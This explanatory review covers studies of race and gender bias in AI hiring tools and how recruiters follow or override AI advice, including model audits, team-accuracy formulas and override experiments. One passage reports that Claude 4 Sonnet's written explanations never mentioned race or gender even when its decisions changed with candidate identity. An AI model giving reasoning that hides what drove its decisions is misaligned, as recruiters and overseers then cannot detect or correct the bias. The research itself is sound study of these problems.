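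The result also depended on the choice of names and the length of the résumés. Some names are much more common than others in the text that models learn from, so Wilson and Caliskan took the frequency of names into account when choosing them. Doing this differently could switch which race the models favoured in most tests. Shortening the résumés, which makes the name a larger part of the text, increased the number of biased outcomes by 22.2%.

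### Newer language models

Most of the language models that Gao and colleagues tested lean the other way, though usually not by much. The table shows seven of the 14. A positive number means the model favoured Black candidates or women, and an asterisk marks a gap significant at the 1% level.

| Model | Released | Black minus white (percentage points) | Women minus men (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
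| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | −2.12* | −1.92* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | +0.35 | +5.80* |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | +0.61* | +1.85* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | +3.01* | +0.84* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | +1.04* | +2.12* |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | +0.14 | −0.11 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | +1.60* | +0.67* |

GPT-3.5 was the only model that significantly favoured white names or men. After correcting for multiple tests, seven of the 13 newer models favoured Black names, and nine of the 12 with gender results favoured women. In every newer model except Llama 3.1 8B, the racial gap was smaller than the one Kline and colleagues found among employers. The largest gap in the audit was Claude 3 Haiku's preference for women, at 5.8 percentage points. Because that model accepted only about a quarter of candidates, men's selection rate was about 0.79 of women's, close to the four-fifths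 rule's threshold of 0.8.

Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, but they tested only one model from 2023. Several of the newer ones are small, cheap versions, which may behave differently from their developers' best models. GPT-oss-120b also accepted 13% of candidates in the race test but 45% in the gender test, with the same instructions. This difference is unexplained, but something other than the names evidently affected the model's answers far more than the names did.

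Averages by race or gender can also hide a bias against a smaller group. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* summarises an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés, in which leading models favoured women but put Black men at a disadvantage. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash score 10,800 invented freelancer profiles. Women's names and Arabic names changed the scores very little on average, but the model weighted skills and experience differently across groups.

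### Why the audits disagree

Gao and colleagues suggest that the lean changed because of alignment training, which trains a model to behave as its developers want. They did not test this. The age of the model can't fully explain the change, because GPT-3.5 has leaned both ways. Wang and Wu found in *JobFair* (2024) that seven of ten language models were significantly biased against men in at least one industry. According to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), GPT-3.5 was among the models that showed this bias in every industry tested.

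Which gender a model favours also depends on the task. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, gave small open models 332,044 Indian job adverts and asked whether to interview "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", two equally qualified candidates. Women's share of the picks ranged from 1.4% with one model to 87.3% with another, and most models favoured men. Llama 3.1 8B, which slightly favoured women in Gao and colleagues' test, picked them only 41% of the time here. The models had no résumés, only the advert and the candidates' gender to go on, so the test is better at revealing stereotypes about jobs than at predicting how a model would screen real applicants.

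Models that favor women in hiring can still offer the same women lower pay than men. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested an older group of models that were 14% more likely to hire women than men with identical résumés. Most of these models offered women lower salaries, though the overall gap was less than three cents on the dollar.

Keita and colleagues also found that all five models they tested estimated salaries 1% to 2.8% higher for men. GPT-4o-mini, which favoured women in Gao and colleagues' yes/no test, estimated $899 more for men when it played an ordinary recruiter. However, the résumés also differed in wording, with words such as "decisive" in the men's and "empathetic" in the women's. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they explained between a third and three fifths of the gap.

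When recent language models assess full résumés, the largest gaps between groups come from changes to the prompt, the instructions that the model receives. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no bias with simple prompts that warned against discrimination. They then kept the warning but added details such as a real employer's name, location and culture. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points when the details were about Meta. Across all the models and prompts, gaps reached 12 points, always in favour of Black candidates or women. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

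Asking the models to explain their reasoning before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The explanations never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's identity, so a recruiter reading them would have seen no sign of the bias.

The wording of the job advert can push scores the other way. Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested six small open models on profiles that stated the candidate's gender or race outright. Adverts with words such as "competitive" lowered women's scores, and adverts that asked for "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of candidates who weren't white. The same model could therefore favour women when advising a recruiter on one vacancy and men on the next.

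Some audits seem to conflict because they measure different things. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, removed the names from about 10,000 real applications and compared how often models gave each racial group a high score. Across nine language models, the group with the lowest rate received high scores 0.64 to 0.81 times as often as the group with the highest. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and reported a much more equal ratio of 0.96 for their own product.

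These ratios are compatible with the name-swapping audits. Real applicants differ in experience and education, so a model could produce unequal rates even if identity had no effect on its decisions. The headline ratios also compare the two most extreme of seven groups, which for GPT-4o were Native American and Asian applicants. GPT-4o's rate for Black applicants was 0.96 times its rate for white applicants.

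### Screening algorithms in real use

Employers also use hiring algorithms that don't use résumés. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) draws on records from one vendor, pymetrics, covering about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. The data agreement did not allow the company to edit or veto the research.

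Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The classifier then recommended applicants who played like the employees. It did not use applicants' names, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each classifier before using it.

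Across all positions, the algorithms recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The rate for Black applicants was 0.90 times the rate for white applicants, which is above the four-fifths threshold. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of positions, on Asian applicants in 5.3% and on white applicants in 0.5%. They counted a position only if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after a correction for testing many positions.

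An invented example shows how a total can hide this. Suppose two jobs each attract 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants.

| Job | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 600 | 420 | 0.70 |
| Second job | 500 | 580 | 1.16 |
| Both jobs | 1,100 | 1,000 | 0.91 |

The total passes the four-fifths rule, but that doesn't help the Black applicants for the first job. In the real data, the positions with an adverse impact received 26% of applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people. A recruiter fills one position at a time, so a vendor's overall ratio is a poor guide to the advice they will get.

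The study is limited because about 60% of applicants did not state their race. The researchers also had no measure of who would have done the job well, so they can't tell how many rejections were mistakes. Employers typically rejected everyone the algorithm did not recommend, which gave people little chance to correct it. *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* notes that developers are now building new tools on language models and agents, and that much of the technology's impact is still unclear.

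### What a chooser would receive

If the candidates are equally qualified, advice from a recent language model will probably lean slightly towards women, and either slightly towards Black candidates or towards neither race. I wouldn't rely on this for any particular tool, because a description of the employer could widen the lean to around ten points and the wording of the advert could reverse it. Employers need to test a model with the prompts, adverts and kind of task they will use, and check the results for each position.

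The team's bias also depends on how often the recruiter follows the model's advice, so even a precise audit of the model would not measure it. Suppose the recruiter's own gender gap is −0.06 and the model's is +0.04. If the recruiter follows a random tenth of the advice, roughly the rate in the Joint Research Centre experiment, the team still favours men, with a gap of −0.05. If the recruiter follows a random four fifths, close to the highest rate in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, the team favours women, with a gap of +0.02. If the recruiter follows the advice selectively, the team could favour men even more than the recruiter did alone.

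## What makes people follow or question advice

At least five explanations could account for why people follow a model's advice about a tenth of the time in one experiment and four fifths of the time in another:

- People follow advice they can understand. If so, showing them a model's reasons should make them follow it more. If they really do understand it, they should also catch more of its mistakes.
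- People accept mistakes that look reasonable. They should then catch a model's odd mistakes and miss its believable ones, however accurate it is overall.
- People stop checking when the adviser seems good. A more accurate model should then lead them to spend less time on each candidate and to accept a larger share of its mistakes.
- People run out of time, so they should follow advice more when they have less time per candidate.
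- People follow advice that agrees with what they already think. Two people who see the same recommendation should then respond differently. Selective adherence is one form of this.

### Advice that comes with reasons

Schoeffer and colleagues showed 600 people 14 short biographies, one at a time, and asked whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same 14 recommendations from an AI. A third of the participants saw only the recommendations. Another third also saw highlights on the words that had counted most, all related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The rest saw highlights on words that predict gender, such as "husband" and "wife" or, less obviously, "dance" and "engineering".

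The highlights were genuine because the researchers trained a separate model on each set of words. They chose biographies on which the two models agreed. Both models worked much like Peng and colleagues' bag-of-words model, so neither was harder to understand than the other. The recommendations were right for eight of the 14 people. All six mistakes fitted the stereotype, as the models labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

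Highlighting the reasons for the AI's recommendations didn't help people decide correctly. They were right 59.5% of the time without highlights, 56.9% with job-related highlights and 58.0% with gendered ones, and the differences were not significant (p = .26). Someone who followed every recommendation would have been right 57.1% of the time.

People rejected more of the AI's recommendations when the highlights showed gendered words than when they showed job-related ones (p = .005). *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's summary from the University of Texas, reports a difference of 4.5 percentage points. But people were no better at telling which recommendations to reject, and the additional ones they rejected included correct advice as well as mistakes.

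People seem to have reacted to how fair the AI looked. They rated its fairness at 2.5 out of 5 when it highlighted gendered words and 3.5 when it highlighted job-related ones, although its recommendations were identical. Those who gave it the lowest rating overrode 52% of its recommendations, and those who gave it the highest overrode 31%. A supplier could exploit this by highlighting only job-related words, which would make a biased tool look fair and discourage recruiters from questioning it.

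### Fairer results without better judgement

Without highlights, participants mistook 41.3% of the women professors for teachers and 21.9% of the men, a gap of about 19 percentage points. The gap fell to 9.7 points with gendered highlights and grew with job-related ones.

Schoeffer and colleagues state that the gap was smaller because errors shifted from women to men, not because people judged better. People mistook fewer women professors and more men professors for teachers, though both changes were only marginally significant.

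Even random overriding would have narrowed the gap. The AI labelled three of the four women professors as teachers and none of the three men, so if people override a random share of its recommendations:

gap = 0.75 − 1.5 × share overridden

People could have produced the whole fall by overriding six or seven more recommendations in every hundred, for no particular reason. Schoeffer and colleagues think that people were resisting stereotypes in particular. They may be right, but 12 of the 14 recommendations fitted the stereotype, so a person who distrusted the AI in general would have behaved almost identically. Only the other two biographies could separate the explanations. The gendered highlights did not detectably increase overriding on those two, which favours the researchers' explanation but is very little evidence.

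These results are evidence against the idea that people follow advice because they understand it. Participants in both groups with highlights could see the reasons equally well, but their response depended on whether the reasons looked legitimate. There was also some sign that participants' own views mattered, since they overrode "teacher" more readily than "professor" for both men and women, perhaps because they didn't want to give anyone the less prestigious title.

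Explanations may help more if they describe the bias directly. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, a 2026 study of parole decisions, found that explanations about fairness reduced bias but did not significantly change automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's recommendation without thinking. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), which also studied a task outside hiring, found that ordinary explanations made people agree more with a model's bias. Telling people about the bias helped when it was indirect, meaning the model used a characteristic that stands in for group membership.

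People may also prefer not to know why an AI gave its advice. Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as lending officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000 loans. They often chose not to see why an AI had rated one borrower as riskier than another, even though the explanation could have revealed that race or gender influenced the rating. They were most likely to skip the explanation when their bonus depended on the loans being repaid. Recruiters whose pay depends on filling vacancies could have a similar reason to avoid explanations of AI advice.

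### When the adviser seems good

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* gives the fullest account of the idea that people stop checking a good adviser. In its formal model, a recruiter can either rely on an AI or make the effort to check the candidate, and checking always reveals the right answer.

Suppose a correct decision is worth 1, and checking the AI's advice always leads to a correct decision but takes effort worth 0.2. Checking is then worth 0.80 overall. If the AI is right 75% of the time, relying on it is worth 0.75 on average, so the recruiter checks and is never wrong. If the AI is right 85% of the time, relying on it is worth 0.85, so the recruiter stops checking and makes worse decisions than with the less accurate AI, getting 15% of cases wrong.

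Dell'Acqua tested this on 181 professional recruiters. He hired them through a freelance platform for an hour at their usual rate and offered a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter judged 44 applications for a software engineering job, one at a time, and could select as many applicants as they liked. He told them to consider only mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so every decision had a right answer.

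He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always, and told them how accurate it was. They did eight practice rounds with the AI and got feedback after each decision before they reviewed the 32 applications that counted. In the table, the figures for recruiters with AI are the average for those without it plus his estimated effects.

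| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

Recruiters followed a better AI more often. But those with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, while those with the 75% AI spent 50% longer. The weaker AI seems to have made recruiters more careful, and the better one seems not to have changed how careful they were. The number of clicks did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

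Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters made better decisions with the worse AI, but the difference in correct decisions was one percentage point and could easily be chance (p = .52). The difference was larger, though only borderline significant (p = .06), on a ten-point score that also took account of recruiters' confidence in each decision. Recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better than those with no AI in Dell'Acqua's results, although Ethan Mollick writes that they did worse, in a passage from his book *Co-Intelligence* that Collins (2024) quotes in *Human-AI collaboration*.

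### Too much trust or too little?

The title of the experiment suggests that recruiters trusted the 85% AI too much. They would in fact have been right 85% of the time if they had copied it, and on their own judgement they managed only 74%. The published figures are enough to work out where the mistakes came from:

share of decisions in which people accept a mistake = (following rate + model's error rate − team's accuracy) ÷ 2

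For the 85% AI, this gives (0.74 + 0.15 − 0.74) ÷ 2, so recruiters followed wrong advice in about 7% of decisions. That is roughly half of the AI's mistakes, which fits the idea of falling asleep. But recruiters were wrong in about 26% of decisions, so most of their errors, the other 18 or 19 points, came from rejecting correct advice. Even with the perfect AI, which the instructions described as correct in more than 99% of cases, recruiters rejected 15% of the recommendations. Something similar may happen in real firms. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites a study of 15 service-sector firms in which hires turned out worse on average where managers appeared to make more exceptions to a test's recommendations.

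The same formula implies, strangely, that recruiters accepted only about one in 20 of the 75% AI's mistakes, although people without AI were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Recruiters who ignored the AI completely would still have agreed with it on 61% of applications if their errors had been unrelated to its errors. That is more than the 53% that Dell'Acqua reports. Either these recruiters were extraordinarily good at spotting mistakes or there is a problem with the measure of following.

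Time pressure doesn't explain much here. Recruiters had an hour for 44 applications, or about 80 seconds each, but used only 19 to 30 seconds. They may still have wanted to finish early, since they were charging for the full hour.

Recruiters saw the applicants' names, but Dell'Acqua reports no results by gender or race. The experiment therefore shows how an AI's quality affects recruiters' reliance on it, but not whether they relied on it more when judging some groups than others.

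### Warnings, responsibility and detail

Employers can warn people to be suspicious of the software's advice. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Check the box!* with 93 people, most of them psychology students. Participants used a recruitment dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, with up to ten minutes per job. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it had failed to recognise.

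Everyone received basic instructions. One group also read a description of how the AI worked, a warning that similar systems make errors, and an instruction to check all relevant information. Another group read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. The researchers also varied the first screen, which showed either a single matching score for each applicant or separate ratings for education, abilities, and personality.

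| Group | Detailed pages opened, first job | Correct choices out of five, first job | Correct choices out of five, second job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 8.3 | 4.10 | 4.46 |
| Warning about errors | 15.2 | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Reminder of responsibility | 10.5 | 4.16 | 4.19 |

The warning made people look at more information. For the first job, they opened nearly twice as many detailed pages as the group with basic instructions (p = .03). For the second, they spent twice as long reading transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot. They rated their own decisions more highly but did not choose significantly better applicants in either task.

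One reason may be that the warned group looked in the wrong place. The dashboard's mistakes were visible only in the applicants' profiles, where this group spent slightly less total time than the group with basic instructions, though the difference wasn't significant. On the second job, they spent their extra time on the chatbot transcripts, which couldn't reveal the mistakes.

The task was also too easy to show much improvement, since every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of around half a correct choice. An experiment with a harder task and more people might show that warnings help. Vicente and Matute's experiments on tissue samples suggest that warnings help only partly.

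People who were reminded of their responsibility reported feeling more responsible, but the reminder did not change how much they checked or whom they chose. Kupfer and colleagues point to earlier research in which people performed better when they were responsible for how they reached a decision, but not when they were responsible for the outcome. People given separate ratings spent longer on the first screen, perhaps only because there was more to read. The separate ratings had no significant effect on the rest of the search or on the choices.

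One of the five explanations does fit the fact that participants caught so many of these mistakes. People may accept advice mostly when they can't show that it is wrong. Anyone can check whether a qualification is missing, but a biography that could belong to a professor or a teacher gives a reader little evidence for judging the advice. To test this, researchers could first have other people rate how believable each mistake is, then see whether the ratings predict which mistakes choosers miss.

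### Delayed advice and written reasons

A recommendation has less chance to shape a recruiter's view if the recruiter sees it only after forming one. Langer and colleagues compared the two orders in 2021, and according to Kupfer and colleagues, people who received an automated ranking before looking at the candidates were less satisfied with their decisions and less confident in their own abilities than those who received it afterwards. Neither outcome measures bias. Showing the advice later could even make selective adherence worse, because people who have already chosen a favourite know which advice they want to reject.

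Asking recruiters to justify their choices in writing is a popular proposal with even less evidence behind it. Kupfer and colleagues told the responsibility group to expect questions about their reasoning but never asked any, so the experiment tested only the effect of expecting to explain. Writing down a reason for each choice might work differently, especially if recruiters have to do it before seeing the advice.

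None of these experiments used a language model as the adviser. This could matter especially for explanations, because a language model can write a fluent case for any candidate, and readers may find that more persuasive than a few highlighted words.

### Which measures changed bias

| Measure | Experiment | Effect on following or checking | Effect on bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighting gendered words | Schoeffer and colleagues | More overriding than with job-related words | Smaller gap in errors |
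| Highlighting job-related words | Schoeffer and colleagues | Fewer corrections of mistakes about men | Larger gap in errors |
| Explaining the model's fairness | *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* | No significant change in automation bias | Reduced |
| Disclosing an indirect bias | *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* | Less agreement with the model's bias | Reduced |
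| Flagging a risk without saying what to do | Adam and colleagues | Biased advice had no clear influence | Decisions stayed unbiased |
| Association test before choosing | Wilson and colleagues | No clear change in response to advice | Fewer stereotyped choices overall |
| Less accurate AI | Dell’Acqua | Less following, more time spent | Not reported |
| Warning about errors | Kupfer and colleagues | More pages opened | Not measured |
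| Reminder of responsibility | Kupfer and colleagues | None | Not measured |
| Separate ratings instead of one score | Kupfer and colleagues | More time on the first screen only | Not measured |

The measures that reduced bias either gave people information about the bias itself or changed the action the advice called for. General appeals to be careful at most changed how much people checked, and the hiring studies of these appeals didn't measure bias between groups.

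Making people more suspicious of a model can also make their choices more biased. If they follow it less, their choices move closer to what they would have been without it, which reduces bias only if the model is more biased than they are. Suppose a recruiter has a gender gap of −0.10 and follows a neutral model on a random half of slates, giving the team a gap of −0.05. If a warning makes the recruiter follow the model on only a quarter of slates, the team's gap widens to −0.075. With a neutral recruiter and a model whose gap is −0.20, the same warning would halve the team's gap from −0.10 to −0.05.

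An experiment on any of these measures therefore needs a group that chooses without advice. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends comparing that group with two others, one that sees only a prediction and one that also sees reasons linked to evidence. It also recommends checking whether reviewers defer to the system more for some groups of candidates than for others. Schoeffer and colleagues had no group without advice, so even the smaller gap they found, 9.7 points, may be wider than the gap people would have produced on their own.

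## Whether a more accurate team is a more biased one

Recruiters who follow a good model more closely will usually pick more of the qualified candidates. Whether they also choose more fairly depends on how the model's gender gap compares with their own.

The simplest way to work out the effect is to assume that a person copies the model's picks on a random share of slates, c, and chooses on the other slates as they would alone:

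team's true positive rate = (1 − c) × person's rate + c × model's rate

team's gender gap = (1 − c) × person's gap + c × model's gap

Both results then lie between the person's and the model's. If the person and the model lean the same way, copying the model makes the team less biased than the person when the model leans less strongly, and more biased when it leans more strongly. The team's gap can be smaller than both only if the person and the model lean in opposite directions, or if people follow the advice selectively, so that c differs between women and men. At Jobindex, Kaya and Bogers found that recruiters produced fairer lists than the AI alone, so by this formula, copying the AI more often would make their lists less fair.

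The two formulas also show how much bias comes with each gain in accuracy:

change in gap per point of accuracy = (model's gap − person's gap) ÷ (model's rate − person's rate)

The share c drops out. Copying more moves the team further along a line whose slope depends only on the person and the model.

### Surgeons

The 2022 experiment by Peng and colleagues is a good test of the formula, because they measured people alone, models alone and teams on the same slates. For surgeons, people's true positive rate was 0.61 alone and 0.74 with the bag-of-words model, which scored 0.82 by itself. So:

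c = (0.74 − 0.61) ÷ (0.82 − 0.61) ≈ 0.62

predicted gap = 0.38 × (−0.06) + 0.62 × (−0.16) ≈ −0.12

| Surgeon slates | Bag-of-words model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Share of slates copied (c) | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Person's gap | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Model's gap | −0.16 | −0.07 |
| Team's gap, predicted | −0.12 | −0.06 |
| Team's gap, observed | −0.16 | −0.03 |

Peng and colleagues made a similar comparison in a chart, with a straight line from people alone to each model. The team with the neural network landed closer to parity than its line, and the team with the bag-of-words model landed further away. Peng and colleagues read this as evidence that the neural network reduced bias and the bag-of-words model caused it. But the observed gaps differ from those predicted by the lines by only 0.03 and 0.04, and each difference has a standard error of about 0.04.

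The formula predicts the gaps about as well in the other occupations. Across all six occupations and both models, all 12 observed gaps are within about 1.6 standard errors of the predictions. The experiment is too small to rule out subtler effects, but random copying is enough to explain the gaps.

People who copy at random should also accept bad advice as readily as good advice, and the published figures suggest that they did. When the bag-of-words model disagreed with what people would have decided alone, they switched to its answer about 55% of the time, whether it was right or wrong. With the neural network, they switched about 30% of the time when it was right and 31% when it was wrong. These are rough estimates because the people who decided alone were not the same people who received advice.

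The effect of greater accuracy on bias varied a lot between occupations and models. For surgeons, each ten points of accuracy gained by copying the bag-of-words model should have moved the gap about five points towards men. The same gain from copying the neural network should have moved it by less than half a point. For teachers, people alone favoured women by 0.10 and the bag-of-words model by only 0.04, so copying it should have made choices both more accurate and less biased.

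### Averages over six occupations

Peng and colleagues report results for each occupation but no overall averages. The averages below are simple averages of their figures. They ignore the direction of each gap so that a bias towards women in one occupation doesn't cancel a bias towards men in another.

| Who chooses | Average true positive rate | Average size of gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.58 | 0.05 |
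| Team with random model | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| Team with neural network | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Team with bag-of-words model | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Bag-of-words model alone | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Neural network alone | 0.85 | 0.06 |

Small values in the last column mean little. Even unbiased choosers would show an average gap of about 0.03 on samples of this size, because chance moves each gap away from zero. The 0.02 for the team with the neural network is as low as anyone could expect and may be partly luck. The formula predicts 0.05 for that team and 0.07 for the team with the bag-of-words model.

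Of the two teams that had a trained model, the more accurate one was also the more biased. Peng and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between high team accuracy and low team bias. The other comparisons don't fit that pattern. People were more accurate with the neural network than alone, and their average gap was smaller. The neural network alone was more accurate than the bag-of-words team and also had a smaller gap.

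The trade-off arose because people copied the more biased model, the bag-of-words model, more often than the neural network, for reasons that remain unclear. If they had copied the neural network as often as the bag-of-words model, on about 56% of slates, then by the formula their true positive rate would have averaged 0.73 and their gap 0.05. Both figures are better than the bag-of-words team's.

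Accuracy and fairness can also conflict only so far on this measure, because a team that picked every qualified woman and every qualified man would have no gender gap. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* reports an experiment in which 48 people made parole decisions alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a display of the AI's possible ethnic bias. With the display, they showed less bias by sex and ethnicity and performed better than they did alone. The researchers had built the profiles so that the same criminal histories appeared equally often for Black and white men and women, which meant that nobody could become more accurate by relying on a stereotype.

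### Why the teams fell short of the models

Both teams in Peng and colleagues' study were less accurate than the model that advised them. This follows from the formula whenever the model is better than the person and the person doesn't always copy it. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, prove more generally that a team can never be more accurate than both of its members if it gives the model the same weight in every case. A team can beat both only if the person relies on the model more in the cases where the model is better.

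People are not very good at judging when to follow AI advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 judgements in ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI was right and contradicted people's own judgement, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When it was wrong and contradicted them, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they mostly stuck with their own judgement.

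People disagreed with the AI in about a third of all cases (21% where the AI was right and 13% where it was wrong). Copying it every time would have raised their accuracy by about eight percentage points. On these figures, people gained about seven points by accepting good advice and lost nearly three by accepting bad advice, a net gain of between four and five.

Berger and colleagues recommend that a person and an AI judge each case separately, with a second person deciding whenever they disagree. In all ten datasets, this method was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. They did not measure bias between groups, and the method could preserve a bias that most people share.

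Suppose two recruiters each pick 65% of qualified women and 55% of qualified men, and a neutral model picks 80% of both. If one recruiter copies the model on half of the slates, the true positive rate is 70% and the gap between women and men is 5 percentage points. If instead the second recruiter decides whenever the first disagrees with the model, and everyone's mistakes are independent, the true positive rate rises to 74% but the gap is 9 points, almost as large as the recruiters' own gap of 10. The gap is larger in this case because the second recruiter, who favors women as much as the first, settles the disagreements.

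### When a team beats both its members

A person and a model working together are rarely more accurate than both the person alone and the model alone. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, cite a review of 53 articles that compared all three, in which the team did best in only 16. In their own online hiring game, the team was more accurate than either alone.

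In the game, 1,083 people each decided whether to hire 25 invented applicants. Only the people could see which role each applicant wanted, and only the algorithm had the applicant's personality type. People knew that every engineering applicant was good. They were much less sure about applicants for sales, 60% of whom were good, and communications, 40% of whom were good.

Without advice, people made the right decision 69.5% of the time. An algorithm that gave the best prediction for each personality type was right 76% of the time alone, and people who received its advice were right 76.2% of the time. Another algorithm ignored the engineers and gave the best advice for everyone else. It could be no more accurate than the first if an employer always followed its recommendations, but people who used it were right 81.6% of the time. They mostly overrode it for engineers and followed its advice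 where they needed help.

McLaughlin and Spiess had no data on gender or any other group, but their design shows how a gain in accuracy could hurt a group. The better advice was to reject every applicant with personality type E, although at least half of them were good. If more women than men had been type E, the more accurate team could also have been more biased against women.

Donahue and colleagues prove that a team that is more accurate overall than both the person and the model must do worse than the person alone on at least one type of case. They assume that the team's error on each type lies between the person's and the model's. If the team did better than the person on every type, the model would have to be better than the person on every type too. In that case, the team could do no better than the model.

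Their own example shows the damage. The figures are average errors, so lower is better, and the three types of case are equally common.

| Type of case | Person alone | Model alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.895 |
| Second | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Third | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.255 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Difference between best and worst type | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

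The team has the lowest average error, but it treats the types more unequally than either the person or the model does, and the third type is worse off than before. The types could be groups such as women and men, but they could also be tidy and untidy résumés, in which case few people would object. The theorem guarantees that some type of case ends up worse off, but an employer would have to check which candidates belong to that type.

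### Following advice for men but not for women

If people copy the model at random, the team's gender gap stays between theirs and the model's, but if they follow it selectively, the gap can fall outside that range. For surgeons, people alone picked 58% of the qualified women and 64% of the qualified men, and the bag-of-words model picked 74% and 90%. If people had matched the model on men and ignored it on women, their true positive rate would have been 74%, the same as the real team's, with a gap of 32 percentage points in favor of men. If they had matched it on women and moved about 40% of the way towards it on men, the rate would again have been 74% but with no gap, so one can infer almost nothing about this team's bias from its accuracy.

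Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023), in *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, ask what advice would not widen the gap between groups, however selectively people follow it. Suppose a recruiter picks 60% of qualified men and 50% of qualified women. A fair model that picks 80% of both could widen the gap, because a recruiter who follows it only for men would pick 80% of qualified men and still only 50% of qualified women. If the model instead picked 55% of both, it could never widen the gap, but it would not make the recruiter much better at finding qualified people.

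They prove that advice is safe in this sense only if it meets three conditions:

- Its own gap is no larger than the person's.
- It never gives the group that the person disfavours a lower chance than the person does.
- It never gives the favoured group a higher chance than the person does.

The last two conditions apply to each type of candidate separately. If the person has no gap before getting advice, the only safe advice is to do exactly what they would have done without it.

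The last condition is very restrictive. On the surgeon slates, safe advice could pick no more than 64% of the qualified men, because that is what people managed alone. With a gap of at most 0.06, it could pick no more than 70% of the women. Its true positive rate could therefore be no higher than 0.67, compared with 0.82 for the bag-of-words model and 0.89 for the neural network. (The theorem treats candidates one at a time, so it carries over to slates only roughly.)

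Ge and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to design advice that is fair by itself, more accurate than the person, and safe, meaning that it can't widen the gap in people's decisions even if they follow it selectively. They would give up fairness in the advice itself and accept a model with a gap of its own, provided its advice is safe. In a simulation with criminal sentencing data from Virginia, safe advice performed well on both accuracy and fairness for all 170 judges. The conflict is more severe in some settings than in others, and their test assumes the worst possible pattern of following. The pattern among Peng and colleagues' participants was far from this.

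Real decision-makers sometimes follow advice selectively, though. Ge and colleagues cite a study of Kentucky courts in which a risk assessment tool increased racial disparities in bond decisions because judges overrode its recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

### What it costs to leave out gender

An employer can also try to make the model fairer by withholding information such as gender and nationality from it. In the Joint Research Centre experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, the hiring model trained with gender and nationality was 91.3% accurate, and the one trained without that information was 84.5% accurate. Accuracy fell similarly between the two lending models, from 91.7% to 84.5%.

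The hiring models predicted whether an applicant would be in the top 30% at adding up numbers. Since 70% of applicants were not, a model that always predicted "no" would be right about 70% of the time. Leaving out gender and nationality reduced the hiring model's advantage over that baseline by about a third.

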